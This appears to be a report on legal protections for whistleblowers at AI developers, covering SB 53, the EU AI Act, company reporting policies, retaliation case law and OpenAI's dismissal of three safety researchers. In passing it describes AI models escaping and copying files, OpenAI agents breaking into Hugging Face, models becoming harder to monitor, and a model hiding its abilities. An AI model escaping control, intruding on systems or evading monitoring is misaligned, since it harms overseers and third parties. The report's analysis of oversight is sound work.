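If the company had never released the model, the Paris engineer might lose the argument based on the AI Act and have to rely on French law. The London engineer could still report a danger to health or safety, because the rule covering such reports does not depend on whether a product is on the market.

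The San Francisco engineer could also send the logs to the AI Office, but AIWI notes that EU law would not protect a California-based employee against retaliation. SB 53 does not list the AI Office as a recipient either. However, according to Koivula and Koch, EU protection covers someone outside Europe who has an EU employment contract, so a Paris engineer who transferred to San Francisco might keep it until they signed a new contract under California law.

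## Where a disclosure goes and what the recipient can do with it

If the San Francisco engineer hands over the logs of the model's escape, whistleblower law determines whether the company may punish the engineer. Any action on the disclosure then depends on the recipient, who may need to obtain more evidence, understand it and store it safely.

| Recipient | What it can compel | Ability to judge the logs | Protection of secrets and sources |
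|---|---|---|---|
| Internal channel | Company records and interviews, if managers cooperate | High, but not independent | Material stays inside, but the sender may be easy to identify |
| Board | Any company record; it can also replace executives | Usually needs advisers | Material stays inside |
| State attorney general | Documents and testimony, by subpoena | Limited | Exempt from public records requests |
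| Office of Emergency Services | Little | Limited | Exempt from public records requests |
| SEC | Documents and testimony, by subpoena | Good on statements to investors, weaker on AI | A legal duty to protect the whistleblower's identity |
| Congress | Documents and testimony, but only through a committee | Varies with the staff | Varies with the office |
| Outside evaluator | Nothing | Often high | Depends on its contracts and security |
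| Journalist | Nothing | Varies | Can protect a source, but intends to publish |

### Inside the company

Reporting internally is the fastest way to reach someone who can understand the logs and shut down the server, but the people who handle the reports work for the company. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) cites research finding that people who had reported internally brought more than nine in ten of the retaliation cases against companies under federal whistleblower laws. That doesn't prove reporting internally is riskier, because most people report internally first. About three-quarters of SEC award recipients had first tried to fix the problem within their organization.

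The board has more power than anyone else on the list. It can demand every log, hire its own experts and dismiss the chief executive, but that power is hard to use. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he was back within days after most of the staff threatened to leave. Directors also get most of their information from executives, so an engineer who accuses those executives needs a way to reach the board without going through them.

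### What the companies' policies promise

AIWI considered OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive that any frontier developer had published by January 2026. The 13-page document, which OpenAI (2026) revised that month, applies to employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who provides services to the company. They can report anonymously through a line that the compliance team manages.

The policy handles misconduct and safety concerns differently. For misconduct, the company aims to acknowledge a report within two business days, assigns an investigator and normally gives an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, compliance staff and experts check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They may pass the concern to senior leaders or the board's safety committee. Under the policy, this review is not a formal investigation and has no deadline.

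How an employee words a report could therefore affect how the company handles it. The policy lists noncompliance with OpenAI's safety framework as a safety concern, but it also counts any violation of law as misconduct. Since SB 53 requires large frontier developers to follow their frameworks, an employee who reports a breach should probably cite the statute and ask for a formal investigation.

OpenAI also tells staff that they may go to an outside authority without notifying the company, and it names the SEC, Congress and California's attorney general. Naming Congress is useful because SB 53 may not protect a report to a member of Congress. However, AIWI found nothing in the policy showing that its promises are legally enforceable beyond what statutes already require. The policy treats leaks to the media as misconduct, and OpenAI (2026) says in the accompanying statement that revealing trade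 secrets remains forbidden except in protected disclosures.

AIWI, which had reviewed the earlier three-page policy, judged that the new one at least partly addressed eight of its 13 recommendations. It found no commitment to several things SB 53 requires, including monthly updates to the whistleblower and quarterly reports to directors. The policy has no appeal process and no direct route to the board's safety committee for someone who disagrees with the outcome. A promise to ask for consent before sharing a whistleblower's identity appears only in the appendix for the European Union. OpenAI may do more in practice, but an employee deciding whether to trust the channel can rely only on the document. The policy is more generous than SB 53 in not limiting the anonymous line to covered employees.

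Anthropic has published a policy on reporting suspected violations of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. The reporting policy describes these internal reports as legally protected. In its first review, AIWI could not tell which law that statement relied on, or how far the policy covered research partners and outside workers.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had not published their whistleblowing policies by January 2026, according to AIWI. xAI said it had a policy but kept it private, in answers collected for the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). Google and Microsoft publish general codes of conduct that forbid retaliation, but because they are written for the whole corporation, they give little guidance to someone with an alarming test result.

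The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (November 2025) gave several companies scores out of ten but did not score Microsoft.

| | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 4.9 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 2.2 | 1.0 |
| Range of people protected | 10 | 3 | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Ease of finding the policy | 2 | 10 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Information on reporting outside the company | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 | 3 |

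Google and Anthropic scored well for policies that outsiders couldn't read. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) explains that Anthropic had described its policy in a survey, so its score depended partly on the company's own account. The scores predate OpenAI's revision of its policy and Anthropic's publication of its own, so both companies might do better today.

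A whistleblowing policy is also more useful if the company's safety framework makes commitments that an employee can tell when it has broken. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A framework that matched the best of the 12 on every criterion would have scored 54%.

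Under many of the frameworks, the company "may consider" a major step such as pausing development, so an employee has no breach to report if it doesn't pause. Seven of the 12 scored zero on involving internal auditors, who might otherwise have received the employee's report. Stelling and colleagues assessed written commitments, so a company may behave better or worse than its score suggests. Some frameworks have changed since, including Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which reached version 3.1 in April.

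### California's officials

The attorney general can subpoena documents, question witnesses and sue a developer that breaks SB 53. But LawAI points out that the office has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken a law. So the law may fully protect a covered employee for reporting a catastrophic danger to an official who can do little about it. If the engineer's logs also showed that the company had ignored its own framework, the attorney general would have grounds to sue.

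The attorney general's whistleblower hotline is supposed to refer calls to the appropriate authority. LawAI found that no federal authority had established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks, so it isn't obvious which authority should handle a call about a dangerous AI model.

Staff at the Office of Emergency Services could compare the engineer's account with what the company had told them, which neither the engineer nor a journalist can do. The office receives developers' incident reports and, as METR explains, large developers must also send it their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. But the office mainly coordinates the state's response to disasters and, according to LawAI, lacks clear powers to make a company change its behavior.

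Both offices need specialists, because an official without them might mistake the logs of a staged test for evidence of a real escape, or accept a company's assurance that a real escape was only a test. LawAI recommends that the offices get access to outside expertise and work together.

SB 53 lets both offices share reports with other parts of government, but they must first consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security. LawAI found no requirement that either office keep a whistleblower's identity confidential, so the engineer has less protection than the company's secrets.

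### The SEC and Congress

The SEC can subpoena a company's records and fine it for misleading investors, but it can't order the company to withdraw a dangerous model. It also has an easier question to answer than most recipients do. If the company told investors that its models could not escape, SEC lawyers could check that statement against the logs without estimating how much harm the escape might have caused. They would still need technical help if the company argued that the copied files were incomplete or useless.

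Federal law generally forbids the SEC from revealing information that could identify a whistleblower. Whistleblowers can also file anonymously through a lawyer. But the agency may have become less active. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), the law firm Debevoise's advice to companies, noted reduced enforcement and lower whistleblower awards but said that regulators still prioritized conduct involving AI.

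Congress can investigate a danger even if the company broke no law. A committee can subpoena the company's logs and question executives under oath, but an individual member can only ask for information. That is why OpenAI could refuse to answer Pat Ryan's questions about its agents. A whistleblower would probably do better to approach a committee chair, or a member who could persuade one.

Members of Congress are also free to publicize what they learn. The Constitution protects them from lawsuits over what they say in debate, so a member could read the logs aloud in the chamber. Some committees have secure rooms and staff with security clearances, but most offices are poorly equipped to store logs that show how to break into a network. The engineer could first send a summary that leaves out the method and offer the full logs once the office can store them safely.

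### Outside evaluators and the White House accord

Evaluators such as METR may be the best judges of the engineer's logs, because their work is testing advanced models. But they depend on developers for access. They can't force a developer to hand over a missing log, and a developer that dislikes their conclusions may not give them access again.

Developers have promised to open up. On September 12, 2026, Altman called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators "employee-like access", according to Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*. On September 29, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using President Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

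- internal controls that monitor what models can do and how they behave
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent external auditor or evaluator that checks them too
- an independent board committee that receives everyone's reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

The accord created no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as an invitation to press ahead and self-police. In December the signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the month and to aim for a board committee meeting by January 31, 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) noted that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

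An "external auditor or evaluator" could do anything from a brief document check to a detailed inspection. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) describes the range. In the most modest review, a large accounting firm examines public documents and organization charts, so it would never see the engineer's logs, and the company announces only that a review took place. In the most thorough, accountants and technical experts also interview staff and inspect the company's monitoring systems. Homewood and colleagues add that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have not told senior management, although others censor themselves. Avani Desai, whose company sells such assessments, asks in *Schellman CEO* (2026) who will audit the auditors. She has a commercial interest in the answer, but the question is fair when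 each developer hires its own auditor.

None of this gives employees a right to approach an evaluator uninvited, and SB 53 still does not list evaluators as protected recipients. Employees whose job is to work with evaluators are in the most uncertain position, because the company may later say they shared too much. Within days of signing the accord, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute that was partly about contact with evaluators. Employees in this role would be wise to get written instructions on what they may share, because an executive's public support for access does not authorize them to disclose anything.

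Legislators could add approved evaluators to that list. The signers of the Right to Warn letter asked companies for something similar in 2024. Security is the main objection. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. In one case, they write, an insider found a weakness during a compliance review and later used it to reach data at the bank Capital One. Legislators could reduce that risk by approving only evaluators that vet their staff, record who opens each file and keep the most sensitive documents in a secure room.

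Whistleblowers may also be able to take a disclosure to the federal task force behind the accord. In October it told developers to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force, so it should be able to handle secret material. A covered employee could argue that it is a "federal authority" under SB 53, but nobody has tested this in court.

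### Journalists

A journalist can't compel a company to produce anything, but publicity can make the company act. OpenAI abandoned its exit agreements within a week of Vox's first report, while the complaint to the SEC about its contracts has had no known result. The publicity relied only on documents that any reader could understand. A reporter given the engineer's logs would have to consult experts, which would mean showing the logs to more people.

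California protects reporters who refuse to name a source, but Congress has passed no equivalent law for federal cases. A careful reporter would leave out details that could help an attacker, but the engineer would have no control over that decision.

### Thirty well-known whistleblowers

There is little data on what happens to people who make these choices, and almost none of it concerns AI. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, drew a random sample from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an advocacy group. The cases run from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. Beri and Baker spent about 90 to 180 minutes on each case, reading interviews, news reports and academic work to fill in 58 fields. They give many results as ranges because some facts were missing. For example, if 17 of the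 30 people suffered retaliation, 10 did not and three cases were unclear, the range would be 57–67%.

Between 20% and 30% of the whistleblowers in the study lost their jobs unjustly in retaliation, and at least 13% received death threats. Half made their first report outside the organization, and at least 83% made their last one outside it. Only four (13%) sought anonymity. All four got it at first, but Chelsea Manning and Reality Winner later lost it. At least 87% seemed to have some moral motive, although at least a third also held a grudge.

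The focus on famous cases probably distorts several of these figures. Anonymous whistleblowers are less likely to become famous, so the true share who seek anonymity is probably higher than 13%, as Beri and Baker acknowledge. The share who eventually reported outside their organization is probably too high, because a problem that a manager quietly fixes rarely makes the news. Retaliation may also be overstated, since a dismissal is more newsworthy than a thank-you. The sample includes only people whose reports succeeded, so it can't show which choices lead to success.

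The moral motives are harder to assess. Whistleblowers have an obvious reason to describe themselves as principled, and people who compile lists of whistleblowers may prefer sympathetic ones. Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case to correct for this. They also cite a study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers that found their main motives were integrity, justice and altruism, even though all of them could expect a share of the money recovered.

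Even without these biases, 30 cases can't support precise estimates. If 17 people in a random sample of 30 had suffered retaliation, the real rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 73%. Most of the cases involved organizations with more than 10,000 employees. At an AI developer, perhaps only a dozen people would have seen a particular test, so anonymity would be much harder to keep.

### An office that pays for tips

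Beri and Baker propose a government whistleblower office for the AI industry. It would accept anonymous tips through a lawyer or an online platform, investigate them, and advise people who are unsure whether what they have seen is a violation. That could help, because at least 40% of the whistleblowers in their sample doubted that anyone would act on their report. The office could also arrange visas for foreign informants and witness protection for people facing violent threats.

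It would pay for successful tips as well. The SEC gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their information, and Beri and Baker suggest that AI employees may need a larger share because they risk such lucrative careers. Money was a motive in only 27% of their cases, but four of the 30 people had used a process that could have paid them. A review of experiments found that rewards make people more likely to report wrongdoing. Evidence is mixed on whether payment weakens moral motives.

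If a reward is a percentage of the penalty, an engineer who reports a catastrophic danger that breaks no law receives nothing, because there is no fine. Even a proven violation of SB 53 would pay little by the industry's standards. A reward of 10% to 30% of its $1 million maximum penalty would be $100,000 to $300,000, far less than the equity Daniel Kokotajlo put at risk when he left OpenAI. Under the SEC's rules, a single maximum penalty under SB 53 would earn no award, because awards require more than $1 million in sanctions.

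Beri and Baker therefore want penalties large enough to outweigh what a company gains by breaking the law. They would keep the whistleblower's reward smaller than the penalty, since otherwise an employee and a company could stage a violation and split the profit. Higher fines would still provide no reward for reporting dangers that are legal. A legislature could pay for those reports from a fixed fund, but officials would then have to decide how much a warning was worth when the disaster never happened.

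Rewards could also attract opportunists. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 fiscal year and gave awards to 47 people. Cases take years and many honest tips lead nowhere, so the small number of awards doesn't mean that nearly all the tips were false. But the program still has to sort through them. Beri and Baker cite criticism that the SEC had only 30 to 50 staff for this work, or roughly 500 to 830 tips each per year.

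They argue that false tips do little harm to compliance unless they succeed. If the office often fined innocent companies, obeying the law would no longer protect a company, so it would have less reason to obey. If the office reliably rejected false tips, that problem would mostly disappear. This argument is persuasive about companies' incentives, but it leaves out the time investigations take. Scarce experts could need weeks to rule out a vague claim that a model is hiding its abilities, and a genuine warning might have to wait until they finish.

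A percentage reward also gives an employee a reason to delay. Someone who reports the first skipped safety test might earn less than someone who waits until the company has skipped ten. The office could discourage this by reducing awards for unreasonable delay, as the SEC can.

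## Proving retaliation

An employee who has reported a danger to the right official can still lose a retaliation case, because they must also connect the report to the punishment, and the company usually holds most of the evidence about why it acted. American courts consider, in order, the disclosure, the employer's knowledge of it, the punishment, the link between the disclosure and the punishment, the employer's defense and the remedy.

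### From the disclosure to the punishment

Suppose a safety tester in California tells the state attorney general that their company skipped a test its safety framework requires. Six weeks later, the company dismisses the tester for poor teamwork.

The tester must first show that the report was a protected disclosure, meaning that it concerned a subject the law covers, went to a recipient the law names, and rested on a reasonable belief. If the report does not meet all three requirements, the claim fails, however unfair the dismissal was. Employment in California is generally "at will", so a company may dismiss someone for a bad reason or no reason, as long as the reason isn't illegal.

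The tester must also show that the company knew about the report or suspected it. This can be hard for someone who reported anonymously, because managers can say they didn't know who did it. The tester might then have to show that the managers guessed, for example because only two people had seen the test schedule. A company may still be liable if the manager who signed the dismissal didn't know about the report. In Staub v. Proctor Hospital (2011), a case about discrimination against a military reservist, the Supreme Court held that an employer can be liable if a biased supervisor's reports lead someone else to fire the employee.

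The punishment, or "adverse action", is easy to prove when the company has dismissed someone. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer to retaliate but doesn't define retaliation, so a court might have to decide whether it includes moving the tester to a team with no access to advanced models, or leaving them out of a share sale.

### Murray v. UBS and the contributing-factor test

The leading case on the causal link began at the bank UBS, where Trevor Murray wrote research on mortgage-backed securities. SEC rules required him to certify that his reports reflected his own views. Murray told his supervisor that two leaders of the trading desk were pressing him to slant them. The supervisor, who had recently given Murray a very strong review, then recommended removing him. UBS dismissed him in early 2012, saying that it was cutting staff. A jury sided with Murray, and the trial court awarded him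 about $900,000 in damages. An appeals court threw out the verdict because the judge had not told jurors that Murray had to prove "retaliatory intent".

In Murray v. UBS Securities (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that employees suing under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act must prove that their report was a *contributing factor* in the employer's decision, but not that anyone bore them ill will. A contributing factor is one that played some part, even a small one. The Court gave the example of an employer who reassigns a whistleblower because it sincerely believes the person would be happier in a job without SEC reporting duties. That employer has still treated the employee worse because of the report.

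SB 53 uses nearly the same test. Under section 1107.1(g), as published by FindLaw, the employee must show by a "preponderance of the evidence" that the protected activity contributed to the punishment. That means more likely than not. The company must then show by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same thing "for legitimate, independent reasons" if the employee had never made the report. California courts describe this higher standard as a high probability. (The subdivision literally refers to an activity "proscribed" by the section. An older California statute has the same slip, and courts read it as meaning protected activity.)

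The difference between the two standards can decide a case. Suppose a judge thinks it 55% likely that the tester's report played some part in the dismissal, and 65% likely that the company would have dismissed the tester anyway. The tester would probably win, because the report probably contributed and 65% is unlikely to count as a high probability, although courts don't set a percentage.

That result may seem harsh to a company that would probably have dismissed the tester anyway. UBS warned that without an intent requirement, innocent employers would be punished for ordinary personnel decisions. The Court answered that Congress had deliberately chosen a test that protects employers less than the usual one in discrimination cases. The choice makes sense when the employer writes the personnel file and employs most of the witnesses.

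New York's section 740 doesn't say that the burden of proof shifts to the employer, and courts there have generally left the employee to prove that the company's stated reason was false or that retaliation was the real one. California's section 1102.5, which covers reports of lawbreaking, does shift the burden, as the state's supreme court confirmed in Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes (2022). An AI employee in New York may therefore have a broader right to report a danger than one in California but a harder time proving why the company fired them. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would also use the contributing-factor test.

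Even under a favorable test, a whistleblower can wait years for a remedy. In February 2025, the appeals court threw out Murray's verdict again. The trial judge had told jurors that a contributing factor is one that "tended to affect" the decision in any way, but the majority held that the report must actually have affected it. Murray faced a new trial thirteen years after his dismissal. That delay is a good reason to value SB 53's early injunctions. A later award might not replace what an AI researcher loses in the meantime, such as unvested shares or access to models that exist only inside the company.

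### The evidence that decides cases

Managers rarely write down that they are firing someone for reporting a problem. Judges and juries have to infer the reason, and the same kinds of evidence come up repeatedly:

- A dismissal soon after a report suggests a link. For reports of lawbreaking, California law presumes retaliation if the punishment comes within 90 days, though the company can rebut this. SB 53's own section has no such presumption. Timing means much less if the company began investigating the employee before the report.
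- A company that normally gives warnings and hears the employee's side looks suspicious if it skips both. It may have a good explanation, such as an urgent need to cut off access to secret files.
- If colleagues broke the same rule and kept their jobs, the rule was probably not the whole reason. The comparison is weak if their breaches were much less serious.
- An explanation that changes over time suggests that the first one was untrue. Adding detail to an explanation is different from replacing it.
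- Good appraisals make a sudden complaint about poor work hard to believe, as in Murray's case. They are less useful against an accusation of misconduct, because excellent employees sometimes leak documents.

The company must prove what it *would* have done, not just what its rules allowed. If the tester's employer had never dismissed anyone for poor teamwork, a written rule allowing it to do so wouldn't help the company much.

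### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

The best-known recent dispute began on October 1, 2026, when The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, who all worked on safety. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently. Wang had co-led the company's work on safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

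OpenAI said that day that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" and so had broken the trust their work required. The company did not say what the information was. Nolan cited a Bloomberg report that at least some of it concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure.

The researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied on October 8 with a four-page letter to three of OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. In the letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they wrote that they believed they had never dealt with outsiders "outside the mandates of our jobs". They also posted the reasons they said OpenAI had given them.

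| | Reason the researcher says OpenAI gave | The researcher's account |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and he tried to follow policies that the company was still developing |
| Balesni | Speaking too much to outside safety organizations | He was working on commitments between companies with the knowledge of executives and board members, consulted his managers, and removed sensitive details before sharing material |
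| Wang | Opening an executive's email | She had been given access for recruiting and had asked for its removal, then opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes |

Balesni's project sought commitments from several companies to keep their models *monitorable*, meaning that people can follow a model's reasoning well enough to catch bad behavior. Korbak had studied why OpenAI's Astra models were harder to monitor than earlier ones. The researchers denied leaking information about less monitorable designs to The Information, which published an article on them on September 1. They said the article had damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They had also heard rumors about a shared board-level memo, but said OpenAI had never raised that allegation with them.

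OpenAI answered the next day that its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", according to The News International's *OpenAI explains why it fired 3 researchers amid ‘suspicious’ exit claims* (2026). The company said it encourages critical debate about safety and does not dismiss people for raising concerns. It told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct with several clear violations, and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. ABC News quoted OpenAI's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

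Both accounts leave important things out. OpenAI has not identified the rules or conduct behind its main accusation, so outsiders cannot check it. It may have good reasons for silence, since details could expose the same sensitive information or harm the people it dismissed. The researchers describe their own intentions, which they have an obvious interest in presenting favorably. Their letter doesn't say exactly what Korbak told METR or what Balesni shared.

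Both sides agree that Balesni shared some material with outsiders and that Wang opened an email not meant for her. They mainly disagree about whether the sharing was allowed, whether opening the email was an innocent mistake, and whether anything worse happened.

### Applying the steps to the public facts

If the researchers spoke only to evaluators such as METR, their claims could fail before a judge considers why OpenAI dismissed them. SB 53 does not list such evaluators as recipients of protected disclosures, and Charlie Bullock of LawAI knew of no other law that would protect a disclosure to one.

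Korbak has said that talking to METR was his job. If true, that is a strong answer to the charge of misconduct, but it doesn't make his conversations protected disclosures. An at-will employer that wrongly concludes someone broke a rule can dismiss them without breaking whistleblower law.

The researchers might have made other disclosures that count. Balesni discussed monitorability with executives and board members. If he told one of them that a model posed a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, or that OpenAI had breached its safety framework, that disclosure could qualify. A discussion about what several companies should promise in future probably would not. The October 8 letter went to people inside OpenAI, but only after the company had dismissed its signers, so it cannot have caused the dismissals.

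Wang's case needs separate treatment because contact with an evaluator is not central to either side's public account. She says she told an executive about the faulty email access, but that is hardly a warning of catastrophe, so she would need to point to some other disclosure to bring a claim under SB 53.

If any of the three made a protected disclosure, the next steps in proving retaliation would depend on who knew about it. Korbak says the head of safety told him the company no longer trusted him. A head of safety is likely to receive internal warnings, but no public evidence shows that this one received a protected report from Korbak. The dismissals are plainly adverse actions.

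The timing is suggestive but fits both accounts. On September 9, a Senate letter published by the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) asked OpenAI whether it had denied METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, any information they requested. A footnote cited a post by Korbak, who lost his job three weeks after the letter. OpenAI might have been punishing him for drawing unwelcome attention to its treatment of evaluators. It might equally have been looking for leaks after the September 1 article and found real violations. SB 53's list of protected disclosures does not include public posts, so even the first explanation would not by itself prove that the dismissal was illegal.

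Koch and two coauthors put more weight on the timing. They point out that OpenAI dismissed the researchers two days after its president signed the White House accord, in which companies agreed to work with an outside auditor or evaluator. This makes the company look inconsistent, but a company can support access for evaluators and still want to decide which files they see.

OpenAI's public explanation concerned sensitive information throughout, and its later reference to a "pattern of misconduct" could simply add detail. A court would be more interested in any gap between OpenAI's public statements and what managers told the researchers. If a manager told Balesni that he had spoken "too much" to safety groups, OpenAI would have to explain how that was a complaint about handling information. Korbak's version is easier to reconcile with the company's, because "the way" he communicated could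 mean that he sent METR something he should not have.

"Loss of trust" is an ambiguous reason. It may mean that managers distrust an employee for sending secret files to an outsider, which is legitimate, or for reporting the company to a regulator, which is not. After Murray, distrust over a report to a regulator would not be a defense in a Sarbanes-Oxley case, even if it were sincere. A California court could read SB 53 differently, but there is little reason to in the law's wording.

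If the claims got that far, OpenAI would have to prove its defense to the higher standard, and its records could do so. Messages to METR might show Korbak sending infrastructure details against a clear instruction. Computer logs could show whether Wang opened one email or fifty, and the IT department should have a record of her request to remove the access. The following facts would probably matter most:

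- what each researcher shared, with whom, and whether a manager had approved it
- whether any of them had reported a catastrophic danger or a violation to a manager, the attorney general or a federal authority, and when
- when OpenAI began its investigation, who asked for it, and whether they knew of such a report
- what the written rules on contact with METR said at the time
- whether OpenAI dismissed other employees who had shared similar material or opened email by mistake

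According to Nolan, California's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI around the time of the dismissals as part of an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks related to its models. If one of the researchers had already spoken to that office and OpenAI knew, the claim would be much stronger. None of them has said publicly that this happened.

No lawsuit or agency complaint by the three appears to have become public by early December 2026. That is little indication of how strong their claims are, because California generally allows three years to sue under section 1102.5, and former employees often negotiate first. If their contracts require arbitration, a case could also begin without any public filing. The pressure on OpenAI has been mostly political. On October 31, twenty House Democrats asked Altman to protect the company's whistleblowers and to keep a pause on its models in place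 until independent oversight existed, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026).

The researchers' letter urges OpenAI to keep working with outside auditors, keep its models monitorable, and set out clearly how employees may work with safety organizations. A court could not easily order these things, and the letter doesn't ask for the researchers' jobs back. The researchers say the dismissals have made former colleagues afraid to speak. A judge considering an injunction under SB 53 would have to take that fear into account, but only if the researchers first showed reasonable cause to believe that OpenAI had broken the law.

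### The executive dismissed in January 2026

OpenAI's dismissal of a senior safety executive in January 2026 is hard to judge for a different reason. She had opposed the launch of AI-generated erotica on ChatGPT, but OpenAI accused her of sexual discrimination, which she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*, which relayed reporting by The Wall Street Journal.

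Either side's account could explain the dismissal on its own. The executive's supporters can say that she objected to a profitable product and lost her job within weeks. The company can say that a coworker made a serious complaint about her and that it would have dismissed anyone who behaved as alleged. Both accounts could be partly true, because a manager annoyed by her objections might have treated a genuine complaint more severely than usual.

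She would also have to show that she made a protected disclosure. Sexual content is not a catastrophic risk under SB 53, so an objection based on taste or users' wellbeing would probably not qualify. Section 1102.5 could apply if, for example, she warned that the product would break a law protecting children. It is unclear from the public accounts what she said.

If she passed that step, the history of the coworker's complaint would be crucial. A complaint filed before she objected to the launch would support OpenAI, and one that managers asked for afterward would support her. The court would also want to know whether anyone had interviewed her and what had happened to other executives accused of similar conduct. The court might not have to decide whether she discriminated, because OpenAI could win even with a false complaint if managers honestly believed it and always dismissed people for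 such conduct, and could lose even with a true one if they usually gave a warning.

### When the same act is a disclosure and a breach of policy

The executive's alleged misconduct was unrelated to her objections, so a court could at least consider the two separately. That is much harder when a company dismisses someone for mishandling information. For example, an engineer who emails a secret test report outside the company may expose a danger and break a confidentiality rule in the same act.

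Whether the law protects a disclosure often depends on who received it. Two Boeing auditors, Nicholas Tides and Matthew Neumann, told a Seattle newspaper about what they saw as weaknesses in the company's controls over its financial reporting. Boeing fired them for giving information to the press without permission. In Tides v. Boeing (2011), a federal appeals court ruled that Sarbanes-Oxley did not protect them, because it covers reports to federal agencies, Congress and certain people inside the company, but not to journalists. The court rejected the auditors' argument that a newspaper story could cause the information to reach Congress. A judge might also reject a researcher's argument that information given to METR, an AI evaluation group, would eventually have reached a regulator.

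If the engineer instead emails the report to California's attorney general, the confidentiality rule should be a poor defense under SB 53. The company has to show a legitimate reason for the dismissal that is independent of the protected report. Without that email there would have been no breach, so the company can't use the breach to show that it would have dismissed the engineer anyway.

Most real cases are less clear-cut. The engineer might have opened a folder they had no right to see, copied 10,000 files when 20 would have done, or kept the report on an unprotected laptop. The company could treat each of these as a separate offense, and sometimes it would be right, since a developer that never enforced its rules on handling training methods and model weights would be negligent. But employees often need documents to show that their belief was reasonable, and they may not know which ones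 matter until they have looked. In Erhart v. BofI (2017), a bank auditor had taken files and given some to regulators. A federal judge in San Diego refused to rule before trial that the bank's confidentiality agreement defeated the auditor's defenses. The judge thought the outcome might depend on whether he had been reasonable in what he took and how he protected it.

A vague policy makes the problem worse because the company can decide afterward what it meant. Korbak and colleagues say that OpenAI was developing its rules for the Hugging Face investigation as the work went on. If so, an employee could have shared something in good faith that a manager later sincerely considered a serious breach. With written approval for each type of material, the employee could show that they had permission, and the company could show that anyone who sent something else had broken a rule they knew about.

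## Weighing an insider's claim as evidence

An employee can win a retaliation case over a report that turns out to be wrong, because the law requires only that the employee reasonably believed it. But a finding that the company concealed a risk requires proof. An insider may therefore deserve full protection before there is enough evidence to accept the claim as true.

### From good faith to proof

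American law uses several standards of belief and proof, from the easiest to meet to the hardest.

| Standard | What it requires | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Good faith | An honest belief | Using the anonymous reporting process under SB 53 |
| Reasonable belief | An honest belief with some objective basis | Protection from retaliation |
| Preponderance of the evidence | The claim is more likely true than not | Most civil cases, including investors' fraud suits in federal court |
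| Clear and convincing evidence | The claim is highly probable | Fraud claims in New York, and punitive damages for fraud in California |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | No reasonable doubt remains | Criminal cases |

Good faith and reasonable belief are standards for judging the employee, while the other three are for judging the claim. An engineer who finds a dangerous test result missing from a system card could reasonably believe that the company was hiding it. A court deciding whether the company did hide it would also want to know whether anyone had repeated the test.

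Concealment is also hard to prove because it has several parts. For example, there might be a 70% chance each that the test result was sound, that executives knew of it, and that it made their public statement misleading. If these were independent, the chance of all three would be about 34%. Courts usually have jurors consider each part of a claim separately, so an investor could in theory win on these figures even though concealment probably did not happen.

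Officials can start asking questions without proof. A 20% chance that a company has hidden a dangerous model could easily justify a subpoena, because the burden of an inquiry is small compared with the possible harm, but that chance would be far too low to justify a fine.

### Questions that separate strong claims from weak ones

Journalists, investigators and ordinary readers can ask much the same questions about any insider's claim.

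| Question | Makes the claim stronger | Makes the claim weaker |
|---|---|---|
| How does the insider know? | They ran the test or attended the meeting | A colleague told them |
| Is there a record? | A log, email or memo from the time | Only a recollection |
| How specific is it? | It names a model, a date and a decision | It accuses the company of carelessness |
| Did the insider have access? | They worked with the relevant tests | They worked on something else |
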